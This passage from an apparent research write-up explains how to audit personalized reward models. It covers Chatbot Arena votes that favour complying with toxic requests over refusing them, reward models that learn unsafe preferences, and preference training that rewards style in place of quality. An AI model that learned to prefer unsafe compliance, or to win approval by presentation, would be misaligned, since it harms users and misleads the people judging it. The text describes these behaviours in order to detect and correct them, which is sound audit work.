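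People preferred the edited profiles whether or not the edits improved predictions. Participants in the two editing groups compared a summary of their tastes that used their edits with one that didn't. On a six-point scale centered on zero, they favored the edited profile by 0.47 and 0.64 for dilemmas and by 1.07 and 1.37 for films. The 1.07 comes from the group whose edits did not improve accuracy. An edited profile partly repeats what the person has just said, which may be enough to make it feel right, so user approval is weak evidence that a profile is correct.

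Participants who made no edits also rated predictions from the named basis and the random basis, on pairs where the two generally disagreed. They rated the named basis's predictions higher, by 1.46 points for dilemmas and 2.17 for films. People can thus judge an unnamed basis by what it predicts. Although Ben can't dispute "−0.8 on factor 2", he can correct the prediction "you would pick Answer B", and each correction gives the model another of his choices to fit.

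Neither experiment used chatbot responses. People have had years of practice saying what they like in films. The dimensions of chatbot responses also overlap far more than those of films, so an edit to one would often involve several.

### Finding harmful preferences in the votes

An auditor needs to know what a model rewards across many people, including things that none of them would complain about. Movva and colleagues give the clearest example of named features helping an auditor find this out. Of the five features with the largest effects on Chatbot Arena votes, three were potentially unsafe, and the largest of those three was a dislike of refusals. In the pairs where that feature was strongest, refusing was the correct response to a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly picked the other answer.

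The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of those pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Without any swaps the model got 8.9% right, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps it got 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

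Swapping the labels also changed the public ranking of chatbots, which depends on the same votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

The researchers used the learned feature to locate the pairs, and its description to decide which feature to look at and which way to swap the labels. An auditor without descriptions could have found the same problem, more slowly, by reading the strongest pairs for all 32 features. A model that answers 46.2% of the safety questions correctly still fails most of them. The swapped labels no longer record what voters wanted. Few people would object to that for dangerous requests, but the same procedure could erase a legitimate minority taste, so an audit should record who decided which preferences to overrule.

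Named attributes also let developers limit what they personalize. Movva and colleagues personalized the weight on prose but did not personalize political features, to avoid showing people only views they already hold. With unnamed factors, a developer who wanted to personalize formatting couldn't be sure they weren't personalizing politics too.

### What preference training turns up

Auditors can also examine the chatbot trained with a reward. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The add-on could change the models' behavior only by turning the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down. An AI then used the features' descriptions to pick out those about style, such as punctuation and lists, and those about alignment, such as honesty and safety.

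To find out which features helped fit the preferences, the researchers switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the training loss. A lower loss means a better fit.

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
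| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, while switching off the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that training uses good presentation as a stand-in for quality. That fits the smaller model well, but in the larger one more than half of the improvement remained with both groups of changes switched off, so much of what the add-on learned falls under neither label.

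There are stronger reasons to be cautious about this study. With the add-on, the larger model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7% to zero. Ordinary preference training did not damage the same model's mathematics, so the model may not learn the same things from the two kinds of training. Retraining the add-on without access to style features raised the win rate only to 5.6%. The preference data also came from a version of UltraFeedback labeled by ArmoRM, so a preference for style could be ArmoRM's rather than people's. The study is most useful as a template for audits, because it switches features off and measures what changes, while most audits only read the features' names.

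### Auditing a named basis

A name gives an auditor a claim to test, but it can also end the inquiry too early. A "correctness" score that can't judge computer code still looks reassuring in a report. An audit of a named basis should therefore check the names first and then the effects of the weights:

1. Collect the definition of every attribute, the source of its labels, any corrections to the scores, and the weights for each user or type of prompt.
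2. Test each attribute's name in the same way as a learned factor's, on 100 ordinary answers that two language models rewrite one attribute at a time. The score should agree with people who haven't seen it, and the other scores should hardly move.
3. Answer 200 prompts at the default weights, then again with each weight raised and lowered. Include code, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect shows up only where the behavior has a chance to occur. Compare the answers on all the attributes and on outcomes outside the basis, such as factual errors, working code and refusals. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of 40% is nearly three standard errors below 50%.
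4. Take the choices that the model predicts badly and look for features that separate the winners from the losers, as Movva and colleagues' method does. A strong feature that matches no attribute is missing from the list.
5. Correct what is wrong and repeat step 3. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes one way to do this, which edits a reward model's final layer to weaken its dependence on a chosen attribute and stops before accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Show users the largest remaining side effects next to the control that causes them.

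### Auditing an unnamed basis

An auditor can learn a great deal about an unnamed basis from people's full rewards, which don't depend on the axes:

1. Obtain the basis and everyone's weights, and compute each user's reward for the same few thousand responses. Use these rewards, not the weights, in every later step.
2. Refit the model on separate halves of the raters. If the two fits score the same responses very differently, findings about one fit won't carry over to the next.
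3. Write pairs that differ in one known respect, such as flattering or candid, complying with a dangerous request or refusing it. Record which answer the shared part of the model prefers and what share of users' rewards favor the harmful one. Include pairs with identical wording and different formatting, a check that could have exposed the stray brackets in LoRe's released code.
4. For each pair of real responses, measure how much the reward gap varies between users. Read the 100 pairs with the most variation and 100 random ones, and note whether users differ over layout or over politics and safety.
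5. Find out what future users' weights could do. If two responses have equal scores on every dimension, no weights can separate them, whichever axes the developer uses. If a safe and an unsafe answer have different scores and weights can take either sign, some set of weights will favor the unsafe one. Search for those weights, generate answers with them, and have the developer limit the weights or add a safety penalty that no user can change.
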